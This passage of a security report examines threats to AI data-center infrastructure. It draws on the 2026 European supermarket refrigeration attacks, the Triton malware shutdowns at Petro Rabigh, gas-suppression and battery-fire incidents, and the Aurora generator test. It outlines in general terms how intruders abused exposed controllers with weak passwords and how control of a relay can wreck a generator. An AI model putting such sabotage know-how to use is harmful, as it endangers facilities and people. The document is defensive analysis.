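The water lasted long enough for staff to restart eight chillers by hand. The halls had more time than in the seven-minute example, partly because one chiller was still working, but the delay turned a short electrical fault into a long outage. A deliberate shutdown of the chillers could do the same, so it may be better to reduce the computing load early than to keep it running while staff try to restore cooling.

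Microsoft also reported that the heat had damaged some storage hardware, which slowed the recovery. A processor's protection against overheating does not necessarily cover the disks and other parts around it. But the damage was limited, and most of the disruption came from the shutdown and from restoring services.

Google had a similar failure in London on July 19, 2022, during a record heat wave. It reported that several redundant cooling systems had failed at the same time, and it switched off part of the site to protect the machines. The spare equipment did not help because whatever affected one system affected the others too.

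The accident most like sabotage happened at an Equinix data center in Singapore on October 14, 2023. The government told parliament that a contractor working on a planned upgrade sent a wrong signal that closed the valves of the chilled-water tanks. The temperature rose, the banks DBS and Citibank lost services, and about 2.5 million payment and ATM transactions failed. The contractor had permission to work on the system, so an air gap would not have prevented the mistake.

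In all three accidents, staff could work on the equipment without anyone interfering. An attacker who still controlled the BMS could turn the chillers off again or display false temperatures. Before restarting anything, staff would need to disconnect the BMS and run the chillers and valves from their local controls, and a night shift can do that quickly only if it has practiced.

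## The 2026 attacks on supermarket refrigeration in Europe

On the night of October 11, 2026, intruders took control of refrigeration systems at about 700 French stores and heated the food. A second wave of attacks hit supermarkets in other European countries three weeks later. CISA knew of no attacks exploiting the Trane and Vertiv flaws when it published them, but the supermarket intruders did tamper with cooling controllers.

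A large supermarket often runs its refrigerators and freezers from a central controller. In *Frigo d'importance vitale*, Doriane (2026) explains that controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss let staff monitor the equipment, read alarms and change target temperatures remotely, including through a web page. Ice builds up on the cooling coils, so the controller also regularly stops the cooling to defrost them, often with electric heaters.

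### The October attack in France

The attackers started continuous defrost cycles and set the target temperature to 50 °C, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), an assessment by an internet security company's research team, reports that a defrost cycle at one Intermarché store lasted eight hours. Defrosting is an ordinary function of the controllers, so the attackers did not need to install software.

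Ten days later, Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* reported that the attacks had affected at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores, about 30 Monoprix stores and several Leclerc stores. The French government later put the total at around 700. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) adds that the victims included butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing plants. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, found that the same attackers had also targeted Schneider Electric equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, where the disruption was moderate.

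The French authorities also counted at least 15 fires. Defrost heaters that ran for hours are a plausible cause.

Estimates of the cost vary. The broadcaster BFMTV put the losses at several million euros, while Intermarché's chief executive put them at "tens of millions of euros nationwide in a single day", as quoted in Novaknown's *Hackers Cooked French Supermarket Fridges Through Controllers Danfoss Stopped Patching Years Ago* (2026). Even a total of ten million euros would average only about 14,000 euros per store, but one store in Haguenau lost more than 200,000 euros and another lost tens of thousands, according to Lazzaroni (2026), in *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos d’Intermarché*. These may have been among the worst cases, but they make the higher estimate more believable.

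The attack happened on a Sunday night, when few people would have been in the stores. It is unclear whether alarms alerted anyone or staff found the warm cabinets in the morning. Some stores had to throw away all their perishable food. Coopérative U's chief executive said his teams were working with refrigeration specialists to restore the cooling (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). The head of ANSSI, Vincent Strubel, told owners to disconnect the Danfoss controllers from the internet or strictly limit who could reach them.

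### How the attackers got in

Strubel told a French Senate committee on October 21 that the attackers had not used an advanced technique. The controllers were directly reachable from the internet, with no firewall or separation from other networks, and only weak passwords protected their settings. He rejected some analysts' suggestion that the attackers had exploited recently published flaws. Since 2014, ANSSI had advised against connecting industrial equipment directly to the internet, but had no power to make supermarkets comply.

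DomainTools Investigations goes further and blames default passwords and settings left unchanged since installation. It calls the method "trivial". Strubel's testimony about weak passwords supports the general point, though those passwords were not necessarily defaults.

B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026) quotes Danfoss as saying that most of the affected controllers were old. Novaknown reports that the company stopped updating the two main models in 2016 and 2021. Analysts cited in *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* found more than 1,300 control pages open to the internet, 85 percent of them running outdated software. Updates would have fixed known flaws but would not have stopped an intruder who guessed the password.

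Danfoss also said the attack had not affected its own computer systems. If so, the attackers reached hundreds of stores without going through the manufacturer, presumably by automating the same few steps.

The attackers also made no apparent effort to hide what they were doing. Claroty had shown that a compromised Danfoss controller could switch off the cooling while still reporting normal temperatures to staff. A store that relied on those readings might then have sold unsafe food.

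### The November wave

The second wave came on the night of November 1, also a Sunday. *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (gHale, 2026) lists dozens of stores in Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. DomainTools Investigations adds Portugal, Germany, Italy and Romania, and says British authorities confirmed attempted break-ins at meat-processing businesses.

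This time the attackers mainly compromised a different product, the XWEB controllers that the American company Copeland sells under its Dixell brand, according to *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (Coker, 2026). Dixell equipment had already been involved to a small extent in October. *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) reported problems at two or more French stores that used it. Choosing a different manufacturer from its neighbors therefore protected a supermarket only until the attackers targeted that manufacturer's product too.

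Attackers also tampered with cold storage at three sites of France's national blood service. Coker reports a temperature of 110 °C, which was more likely the target the attackers set than a temperature the rooms reached. DomainTools Investigations reports that independent monitoring prevented the loss of the stored medical products. This matters for AI campuses because it shows that a separate sensor can warn staff in time even when an attacker controls the cooling.

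Many owners seem to have disconnected their equipment after the attacks. By November 5, the internet-scanning company Censys had measured a 53 percent fall in the number of Danfoss and Copeland refrigeration controllers reachable from the internet. Coker notes that action by internet providers could also explain part of the fall.

### Iran, Russia and the evidence

On November 9 the French government blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Its five-page report came from a center that brings together ANSSI, the military's cyber command and two intelligence services. France summoned Iran's ambassador and promised to seek European sanctions. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into the unit's leader and two deputies. Poireault (2026) reports in *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* that France requested international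 arrest warrants.

The prosecutors said investigators had recognized the unit's usual methods, including the use of Farsi and internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. Attackers can fake both the language and the addresses. The unit is a credible suspect because investigators had previously linked it to attacks on industrial controllers at American water utilities. However, many groups break into poorly protected controllers. The intelligence services may have stronger, unpublished evidence.

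Others had suspected Russia. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) summarizes a report in which the head of the security company Lupovis linked the attacks to Russia, although experts said it was too early to be sure. On the same day, November 4, two pro-Russian hacker groups claimed responsibility in a video that contained only details already public, according to DomainTools Investigations. Kitson's *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets* (2026) reports that the Kremlin denied any involvement.

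Romania's national cybersecurity director said the attacks were so simple that he did not suspect a state. That is a weak reason, since a government can also choose a simple method if it works.

As DomainTools Investigations concludes, neither the French accusation nor the Russian groups' claim has been independently confirmed. The French accusation deserves more weight because it comes from agencies that investigated the break-ins. But it covers only the October attack in France, so someone else may have copied the method in November.

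### The fact sheet from CISA and the FBI

On November 5, CISA, the FBI and three other US agencies published a fact sheet on industrial refrigeration. The agencies said they knew of attacks on these systems "globally". The fact sheet does not name a manufacturer or an attacker, according to IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026). The fact sheet lists three methods of attack: bypassing the login, inserting code and exploiting weak settings. This is broader than Strubel's explanation of the French attack, because the agencies were warning about refrigeration controllers in general.

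The agencies say attackers could force units into continuous heating and defrosting, which could spoil stock, start fires and shorten the life of the equipment. People could fall ill from food stored at unsafe temperatures. Operators might also be unable to see the current temperatures.

In the fact sheet, the agencies tell operators to take controllers off the public internet and put any essential remote access behind an up-to-date firewall. They also tell operators to put OT devices on a separate network, replace default passwords, install updates and retire equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports. Their other recommendations are to limit which computers can change settings, keep tested backups offline and record network activity.

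IntelFusions' last recommendation is the most relevant to an isolated campus. Operators should define reasonable limits for set points and raise an alarm when a setting goes outside them. It argues that such limits reduce the damage an intruder can do, no matter whose password he has. But the limits work only if the same password cannot change them, so they should be in the individual cooling units or in a separate device. A temperature limit would not have stopped the long defrost cycles, which need a time limit.

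### One product at many sites

The attackers needed to learn only a few products to interfere with hundreds of businesses. Companies that build AI campuses face a similar risk if they use the same controller product at every campus, because an attack that works on one would probably work on the others.

Suppose a company has ten campuses, and for each controller product there is a 5 percent chance per year that an attacker disables every campus that uses it. The company could install one product everywhere or divide the campuses among five products.

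| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least one campus | Chance of losing all ten | Average number lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product at ten campuses | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Five products at two campuses each | 23% | About 1 in 3 million | 0.5 |

Using several products makes a total loss very unlikely, but it increases the chance of losing some campuses and does not reduce the average loss. A company that can move its computing to another campus would benefit from the variety. But if a single training run needs all ten campuses, losing any one could interrupt it, and the company would be better off with one product that it has examined thoroughly.

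In the supermarket attacks, equipment from two manufacturers was exposed to the internet in the same way. This suggests that the calculation is wrong to treat the success of attacks on different products as independent. Using five products adds little protection if the same contractor installs them all with the same password.

Shared equipment also makes recovery harder. Refrigeration companies normally send technicians to one broken system at a time and could not have reached hundreds of stores at once. If several AI campuses lost their cooling on the same night, they might compete for the same manufacturer's specialists, so each campus should be able to run its cooling without those specialists.

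### Limits of the comparison with an AI campus

A store has to discard food that has been too warm for too long, even if the cooling returns. Servers normally work again after a cooling failure because their processors shut down automatically when they get too hot.

The supermarket attackers used the defrost function to warm the food quickly, because a closed freezer can stay cold for hours after its cooling stops. In a data center the servers supply the heat, so an attacker would only have to stop the chillers or pumps.

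Few supermarkets have refrigeration engineers on duty at night, whereas a large AI campus usually has technical staff around the clock. Those staff could switch to manual control, but they might have only minutes to do it.

The most important difference is that the store controllers were reachable from outside. The attackers could find them with a search engine, try passwords from another country and change hundreds of settings in one night. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers had examined the systems beforehand. None of this would be possible at a campus whose cooling controls had no outside connection.

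### Weaknesses that remain offline

Disconnecting a controller leaves its default password in place, so a technician who knows the password could log in during a service visit, and malicious code on the technician's laptop could try it automatically.

Isolating a site from the internet also leaves flaws in the manufacturer's software. RWTA's *When the Temperature Says Everything is Fine…But It Isn’t* reports that Danfoss and Copeland issued updates for flaws in some of their controllers, but these updates would not reach an isolated site automatically. The operator may also be tempted to keep an unsupported controller because nobody can reach it from the internet. The operator should plan to replace controllers before the manufacturer's support ends.

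Keeping systems offline reduces the risk of using one product at many sites but does not eliminate it. An attacker would have to get code into each campus separately, through a contractor or update shared by all of them. If the attacker succeeded, code set to trigger on a preset date could still stop the cooling everywhere at once. Installing an update at one campus and waiting before installing it at the next would expose fewer sites to a bad update, but it would not protect against code set to trigger after the last installation.

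Malware scans would not detect an attack that uses only the controller's ordinary commands. DomainTools Investigations says defenders must instead check who made a change, when, and what the earlier settings were. These checks should be easier at an isolated campus, where few people have access and staff plan most changes in advance. Comparing a controller's program with an approved copy would have exposed Stuxnet, and the comparison should therefore cover the controller's settings too.

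An operator with several isolated campuses also needs a way to warn the others when one is attacked. Their cooling systems may not share a network, so staff would have to telephone. To know whom to call, they need a list of the controllers each campus uses and the contractor that services them.

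## The Triton malware, fire suppression and other safety systems

Large industrial plants limit their controllers' settings and also have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller used only to shut down a process before it becomes dangerous. In 2017, intruders used malware known as Triton or Trisis to reach such a system at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Data centers have their own protective systems, mostly against fire, and these can stop the computers or fail when staff need them.

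### What a safety instrumented system does

An ordinary controller keeps a process within its normal range. A separate safety controller monitors a few critical measurements, such as pressure. If one reaches a dangerous level, the safety controller stops a motor or closes a valve without waiting for an operator's approval. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that this action usually prevents the ordinary controls from keeping the process running.

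A safety controller is a kind of PLC built to stricter standards. The Triconex model at the Saudi plant, made by Schneider Electric, has three processors that run the same program. If one produces a different result from the other two, the controller takes it out of service. Engineers can set the outputs to go to a safe state if every processor fails or the power goes out.

Keeping the safety system separate from the ordinary controls prevents a single fault or intruder from both causing a danger and disabling the protection against it. Owners often connect the two, however. Dragos reports that sharing wiring and support saves money, and that plant managers want the safety system's data. A firewall that only lets the plant read data is safer, and a data diode or a fully separate network is safer still. Engineers then have to go to a dedicated workstation to change the safety program, but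 such changes are rarely needed.

### The two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

In 2019 the energy news outlet E&E News used interviews and unpublished documents to identify the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea coast. The intruders got into its office network through a badly configured firewall. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) dates this break-in to May 2017 at the latest.

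From there they moved to the control network and then to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, blame poor separation of the safety network. The controllers also had a physical key switch that can block changes to their program, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes.

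On June 2, one safety controller tripped and halted operations, although the process seemed normal. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory and concluded that a mechanical fault had caused the trip. The refinery restarted after a week, and the intruders kept their access for two more months.

On the evening of August 4, six controllers tripped. Control room staff again saw nothing unusual, but this time investigators found the malware. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in Triton. The controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the redundant processors had failed a check of their program code.

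The second outage lasted ten days, and the laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000. That seems far too low for what it calls a complete shutdown, since a company with yearly sales of more than $9 billion would normally sell about $250 million of products in ten days. E&E News reports that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain some of the difference.

### What the intruders may have wanted

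The intruders probably did not mean to stop the plant. Security Affairs reports that the security company FireEye, whose subsidiary Mandiant investigated the attack, concluded with "moderate confidence" that the intruders shut it down inadvertently while developing a way to cause physical damage. Sources told E&E News that the intruders wanted lasting access so that they could wait for the right moment.

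The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defense research institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to disable the safety systems while everything appeared normal. A later fault, or a second attack on the ordinary controls, could then have caused an explosion or released toxic gas. No court has tested these allegations. The US Treasury had already sanctioned the institute in October 2020, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*.

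The intruders' ability to cause an explosion does not prove that they planned one. Dragos considered a false shutdown the more likely use of such access, because causing physical damage requires detailed knowledge of the process and of every other layer of protection. The FBI says the intruders later returned to a file server to learn how the plant had responded. They may have wanted to avoid discovery next time.

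A shutdown, which Triton's makers apparently tried to avoid, would be enough for an attacker who wants to interrupt a training run. Dragos points out that an unexplained trip makes engineers doubt the safety system, so they may keep the plant off while they investigate. If a data center's fire panel cut the power for no visible reason, its operator would have to either restart without knowing why or lose more time investigating.

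### The protective systems of a data center

A data center usually has several smaller safety systems, often from different suppliers, rather than one central system like a refinery's. Each can do harm by activating without cause or by failing to activate when needed.

| Protection | Normal action | If it acts without cause | If it fails to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke detection | Raises the alarm and may start suppression | Staff evacuate, and ventilation may stop | A fire grows before anyone knows |
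| Gas or water suppression | Puts out or contains a fire | Noise or water may damage equipment | The fire spreads |
| Emergency power-off | Cuts all power to a room | Every server in the room stops | Firefighters face live equipment |
| Leak detection | Raises an alarm, closes valves or stops pumps | Processors may lose their coolant | Liquid reaches live equipment |
| Battery management | Disconnects batteries that overheat or overcharge | The UPS loses its reserve | A battery may catch fire |
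| Generator protection | Stops an engine that overheats or runs too fast | Backup power fails during an outage | The generator may be wrecked |

Gas systems are common in computer rooms because they leave no water behind. Gert Svensson's *Testing Our Gas-Based Fire Suppression System* describes one at a Swedish computing center. It releases argon and nitrogen from high-pressure bottles to lower the oxygen in the room to about 11 percent, roughly half the normal level. That puts out a fire, but people can still breathe for a short time.

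Many water-based fire suppression systems use pre-action sprinklers, whose pipes stay dry until a detector signals a fire. Each sprinkler head opens only if heat breaks or melts a part inside it, so a false command could fill the pipes but could not make an intact head spray water.

The emergency power-off, usually a button near the exit, is the one control in the building that cuts off all the backup power at once. It has to disconnect the UPS as well as the grid supply, because the batteries would otherwise keep the equipment live.

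Operators may give these systems less attention than the servers. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, said of cooling, fire suppression and access control, "People aren't thinking about that." Ferrante now works for a consultancy that advises on such risks, so he has an interest in the warning.

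### Why one failure is hard to reduce without the other

Engineers can make false activations rarer by requiring more than one detector to agree, but this can make the system more likely to miss a fire. Suppose each smoke detector has a 1 percent chance of being set off by dust from a repair and a 1 percent chance of missing a real fire. If the detectors fail independently, the arrangements compare as follows.

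| Detectors needed to start suppression | Chance of acting on dust | Chance of missing a fire |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, installed alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The third detector reduces both risks, and safety controllers often have three processors for the same reason. An attacker can defeat this protection by taking over the panel that counts the detectors' reports or exploiting a flaw that all three detectors share. At Petro Rabigh, the comparison between processors stopped the attack, but only because the malware contained bugs.

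A disabled safety system may go unnoticed for years, unlike a false activation, which is obvious at once. Seoul Shinmun's *‘74명 사상’ 대전 안전공업 참사, 안전 무시한 ‘인재’* (2026) reports on a factory fire in the South Korean city of Daejeon that killed or injured 74 people. Investigators found that someone had disabled the alarms. An attacker could also disable a data center's detectors long before a fire, but this would cause harm only if a fire occurred.

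### Gas discharges that destroyed disk drives

On September 10, 2016, ING Bank tested the gas suppression system at its main data center in Bucharest. The noise of the escaping gas destroyed dozens of hard drives. A spokeswoman told Motherboard that the drill "went as designed, but we had collateral damage" (*A Loud Sound Just Shut Down a Bank's Data Center*). Customers could not use their cards or online banking for about ten hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Noise from fire drill breaks ING Bank data center* cites a report that the outage affected more than a million people before the bank moved its services to a backup site.

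The noise exceeded 130 decibels, according to a news report archived in News Sniffer's *Fire drill knocks ING bank's data centre offline*. The report also quotes a study in which the engineering company Siemens hypothesized that sound shakes the drive's case and moves the read and write heads off their tracks.

The Bucharest discharge was planned, but on April 18, 2018, a faulty extinguisher system released gas without a fire in a hall that the stock exchange company Nasdaq rented near Stockholm. The noise destroyed disk drives and crashed servers, and the Nordic exchange stayed offline until 2 p.m. The Register's *Noise from blast of gas destroys Digiplex data depot disk drives* (2018) adds that Nasdaq had to import replacement servers and that investigators took some days to find the cause. The site's owner listed silencers on the gas nozzles among its fire protections, so either they did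 not work well enough or this hall lacked them.

A solid-state drive has no spinning disk or moving head, so the mechanism that Siemens proposed cannot affect it. It should survive a discharge much better, although this is an inference from its design and not the result of a test near a gas nozzle. AI clusters often save recent checkpoints on fast solid-state drives and keep older checkpoints and training data on cheaper hard disks. A discharge could therefore leave the latest checkpoint intact but destroy part of the archive. The processors would probably survive, but they could not continue a run if the storage system had crashed.

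To cause a discharge, an attacker would have to control the suppression panel or falsely trigger its detectors. Neither accident shows that anyone can do this remotely. Even a harmless discharge would leave the room without gas protection until a contractor replaced or refilled the bottles, unless the site had a reserve bank.

### The battery fire in Daejeon

The most damaging of these accidents began in a UPS. On the evening of September 26, 2025, 13 workers were replacing lithium-ion batteries in a fifth-floor server room at the National Information Resources Service, the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon. According to The Korea Times (2025), sparks from a battery started a fire that took nearly 22 hours to put out. The fire destroyed 384 batteries. About 100 people evacuated, and one worker had minor burns.

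Officials first counted 647 systems offline. The fire had directly damaged 96 of them, and staff shut down the other 551 to protect them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. The government later raised the total to 709.

The air conditioning was working again less than two days after the fire began, but the computer systems took far longer to restore. Staff had restored 357 of them after 21 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. The 40 most important were all back by October 31. The last systems returned on December 30, after 95 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

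Poor preparation made the outage longer. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that only 4.3 percent of the center's servers had a backup server that could take over immediately. *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* (Jennings-Trace, 2025) reports that the government lost more than 850 terabytes of data that had no backup. According to Asia Business Daily, an official told reporters at the end of October that there had been "no significant data loss". The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless staff recovered much of the data from other copies.

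Investigators have treated the fire as negligence. Police had booked five people within a month, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). State auditors reported in September 2026 that an unregistered company had done the electrical work illegally and that the initial response was poor (김, 2026, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*). According to the article's headline, the crew worked without disconnecting the power, and the manual was on a PC. A campus should keep printed emergency instructions, since its computers may be off during an emergency.

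The fire shows how much damage one battery room can do, but it is not evidence that an attacker could start such a fire through software. Battery packs normally have fuses and other hardware protection as well as management software. A contractor inside the room would have more opportunity to start a fire than a remote intruder.

### Keeping the protections out of an intruder's reach

The protection least exposed to malware is a hard-wired interlock, a switch or relay that physically breaks a circuit when a limit is exceeded. For example, a thermostat can cut power to a heater regardless of what the controller commands. For this reason, Jeffries and colleagues recommend relay-based logic for safety systems. A person with a screwdriver can still bypass a relay, so the cabinet that houses it needs a lock and an alarm.

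Where a protection needs software, the operator should keep it separate from the BMS. The BMS can receive a fire alarm through a simple electrical contact or a data diode, but it should have no way to release gas, silence a detector or cut the power. In many buildings, a fire alarm automatically stops the ventilation. That link can also be one-way, from the fire panel to the fans.

The FBI advises owners to put safety controllers on an isolated network and to connect the computers that program them only to that network. It also recommends locked cabinets, regular checks of the physical keys, and an alarm whenever a key switch is in the programming position. That alarm might have warned Petro Rabigh's staff before either shutdown.

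Local confirmation requires a check by a person or a second instrument before an action that is hard to reverse. A gas fire suppression system can wait until two detectors have triggered, then sound a warning and give people time to leave or to pause the release with a button in the room. This delay is short enough to be reasonable for gas, but a similar delay would be dangerous with an overheating battery, which the protection system must disconnect at once.

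Fire compartments, rooms whose walls and doors hold back a fire for a rated time, require no software. Separate battery rooms keep a UPS fire away from the servers. South Korea has moved the batteries out of the Daejeon server rooms, according to Edaily's *‘행정망 마비’ 되풀이 막을까…윤호중, 화재 1년 국정자원 점검* (2026), but disaster recovery for the center's 97 main systems will not be complete until 2028. An AI campus should also keep a copy of its checkpoints in another compartment, or preferably another building. The large outdoor battery plants at some campuses need similar spacing.

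Operators can confirm that a protection still works only by testing it, but a full test can itself cause damage, as the Bucharest accident showed. The Swedish center instead measured whether its computer halls were airtight enough to hold the gas. Technicians can also test the detectors and release circuit separately, with the gas bottles disconnected, and then have a second person check that everything is reconnected. An operator that wants to release gas should first move its data and switch off the hard disks.

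Contractors' work on the equipment deserves the same care. Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire* reports that on December 3, 2026, South Korea approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing and moving major data center equipment. An isolated campus could add a security check to such procedures by testing every protection a contractor could have altered.

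Staff also need a rule for unexplained trips. At Petro Rabigh, the manufacturer's specialists looked for a broken part in June and missed the intruders. Before returning a controller to service after a trip with no physical cause, engineers should run the program comparison that would have exposed Stuxnet. A spare controller would let them restart sooner and keep the suspect one as evidence.

### Life safety and fire codes

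These defenses cannot be as strict as those on a server, because a fire system exists mainly to protect people. Anyone who sees smoke must be able to raise the alarm, and requiring a password to do so could lead to deaths. A malicious visitor or employee can therefore set off the alarm too. A clear cover and a camera can discourage misuse without delaying someone in danger.

The emergency power-off presents the same conflict. In the United States, the National Electrical Code requires a disconnecting control in computer rooms wired under its special rules for them. An operator that follows the ordinary wiring rules instead can often leave it out, which removes a single button that could stop a whole hall. Firefighters then need another way to cut the power, which the operator has to agree with them in advance.

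Exit doors generally have to open from the inside without a key, and many electrically locked ones must release when the fire alarm sounds. A false alarm could therefore unlock a secure building and send its staff outside just when they need to run the chillers by hand. The operator cannot order staff to stay in a building that may be on fire, but it can post guards outside the exits and put the control room in its own fire compartment, so that an alarm in a computer hall need not empty the control room.

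Fire alarms can also conflict with the air gap. US codes commonly require sprinkler and alarm systems to report to an outside monitoring station, often over a telephone or cellular link, although local officials may accept a constantly staffed post on site. If they insist on the outside station, the fire panel can use a relay to trigger a separate transmitter outside the isolated area, so that the transmitter has no data connection for sending commands back to the panel.

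Fire systems also need regular inspection, usually by licensed outside contractors, and changes to a panel may require approval and new tests. An operator cannot keep these contractors out, but it can escort them and supply the laptop they use. It also cannot search a fire crew before letting them in, so after an emergency, staff should check the rooms the crew entered for anything left behind.

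## The Aurora generator test and on-site power at AI campuses

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by sending commands from a laptop to a protective relay. The Aurora test is the best-known demonstration that an attacker can destroy power equipment through its controls. Some AI campuses now run much larger generators around the clock, and batteries that depend on software.

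### The test and its result

According to Joe Weiss, the consultant who made the back-door claim about Chinese transformers, the US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the test because its earlier hacking demonstrations had not persuaded industry executives to take control-system security seriously (*Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents*, Control Global, 2020). Perry Pederson, who led the project, recalls that he also wanted to convince policymakers without technical training (*Aurora revisited by its original project lead*, Langner, 2014). The basic physics was well known, and he expected the generator to break.

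Planning the test took almost a year and the project cost more than two million dollars, according to Waltman's *Aurora*, which describes the released government files. The generator weighed 27 tons and produced up to 2.25 megawatts, according to Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack*. The test damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling between the engine and the generator, Weiss reports in Control Global's *18 years later* (2025).

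The voltage on the North American grid rises and falls 60 times a second, and a generator connected to it has to turn in step. Before a breaker connects the two, a synchronism check compares their voltage, frequency and phase (the point each has reached in its cycle). If someone connects the generator out of step, the mismatch drives a current through it. *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), a study by EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, explains that this current puts a sudden twisting force on the shaft, which can damage the machine.

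### Whether the test was realistic

Tom Alrich, who blogs about grid security, argues in *Do we still need to worry about a big cyberattack on the power grid?* that the test proved less than its dramatic video suggests. He says several normal protections were missing and someone had switched off a synchronism check beforehand. A real attacker would also have needed the relay's passwords and access to a communications channel, and control room staff should have noticed the change to the relay's settings. A GE Digital Energy technical document also describes the demonstration as relying on disabling the check.

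Weiss denies that anyone rigged the test. In Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora*, he writes that independent consultants set up the protection to industry standards, with the synchronism check on, and that industry observers reviewed it. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, which he wrote with two utility managers and another consultant, also says nobody disabled the protection. Weiss did not run the test himself, but says he checked his recollections with people who worked on it.

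Kevin Perry, a retired grid-security auditor whom Alrich quotes, gives a third version, in which the engineers misconfigured the relay as part of the hack. If he is right, the missing protection is not a flaw in the test, because an intruder with the same access could also have removed it. The test is good evidence that control of a relay can be enough to wreck a generator, but it provides little evidence of how hard it is to gain that control.

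Weiss thinks this kind of attack is fairly easy. He cites a 2016 conference demonstration in which staff of the security company Mission Secure, who had no experience with relays, quickly took control of a widely used modern one. But they had bought the relay, so they did not have to break into a power company first, and a substation manager helped them design realistic attacks. The industrial security company Dragos wrote in 2019 that achieving an Aurora-like effect by manipulating equipment directly is "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible". None of Weiss's examples of such damage is a confirmed attack.

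It is also disputed whether ordinary relays would prevent the damage. *Myth or Reality* (Zeller, 2011) says standard generator protection is insufficient, partly because engineers set it to tolerate brief disturbances so that generators do not disconnect unnecessarily. A synchronism check on the generator's own breaker also does not cover other breakers that can connect the generator to the grid, so Zeller recommends a check at each of those breakers. He works for a relay manufacturer that benefits from such advice, but EPRI also found a possible gap in the usual protection.

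Power companies did little about it at first. In 2010 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, asked nearly 1,900 companies to report on their progress. Three years later, according to Power Magazine, only two utilities were installing relays designed to stop the effect, although each relay cost no more than a few thousand dollars.

### The equipment at risk on a campus

Zeller sees little Aurora risk to a generator that serves only as backup or runs only while disconnected from the grid, which describes most data center diesel generators. Generators that run alongside the grid are more exposed. Generators in a power plant with no grid connection still have to stay synchronized with one another, so each needs a synchronism check.

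The same kind of strain can damage motors. Weiss reports that a local utility's equipment reconnected the power out of step and damaged chiller motors at a US data center. He does not name the site, and says there was too little evidence to tell whether this was an attack or an accident. The damage is plausible, since engineers knew that a badly timed reconnection can break a motor.

Electronic drives give chiller motors some protection because they convert incoming power to direct current and then back to alternating current, so the motor does not have to stay in step with the grid. Weiss thinks the drives themselves could be damaged instead. Battery inverters and server power supplies have no rotating shaft that an Aurora attack could twist.

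### Why AI campuses make their own power

The largest known example is Colossus 2, the campus near Memphis that SpaceX acquired with xAI in 2026. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July, state regulators had counted 69 temporary gas turbines at the plant that supplies it, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Together the turbines could produce about 1,775 megawatts. They average 26 megawatts each, more than ten times the output of the Aurora generator.

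Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub* reports a count of 720 Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, in a July satellite image of the campus. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has confirmed the number, according to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026). If they are the Megapack 2 XL model, which stores about 3.9 megawatt-hours, they could supply roughly 700 megawatts for four hours. Novaknown says the batteries could let the campus leave the grid for that long when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the local power supplier, asks it to use less power.

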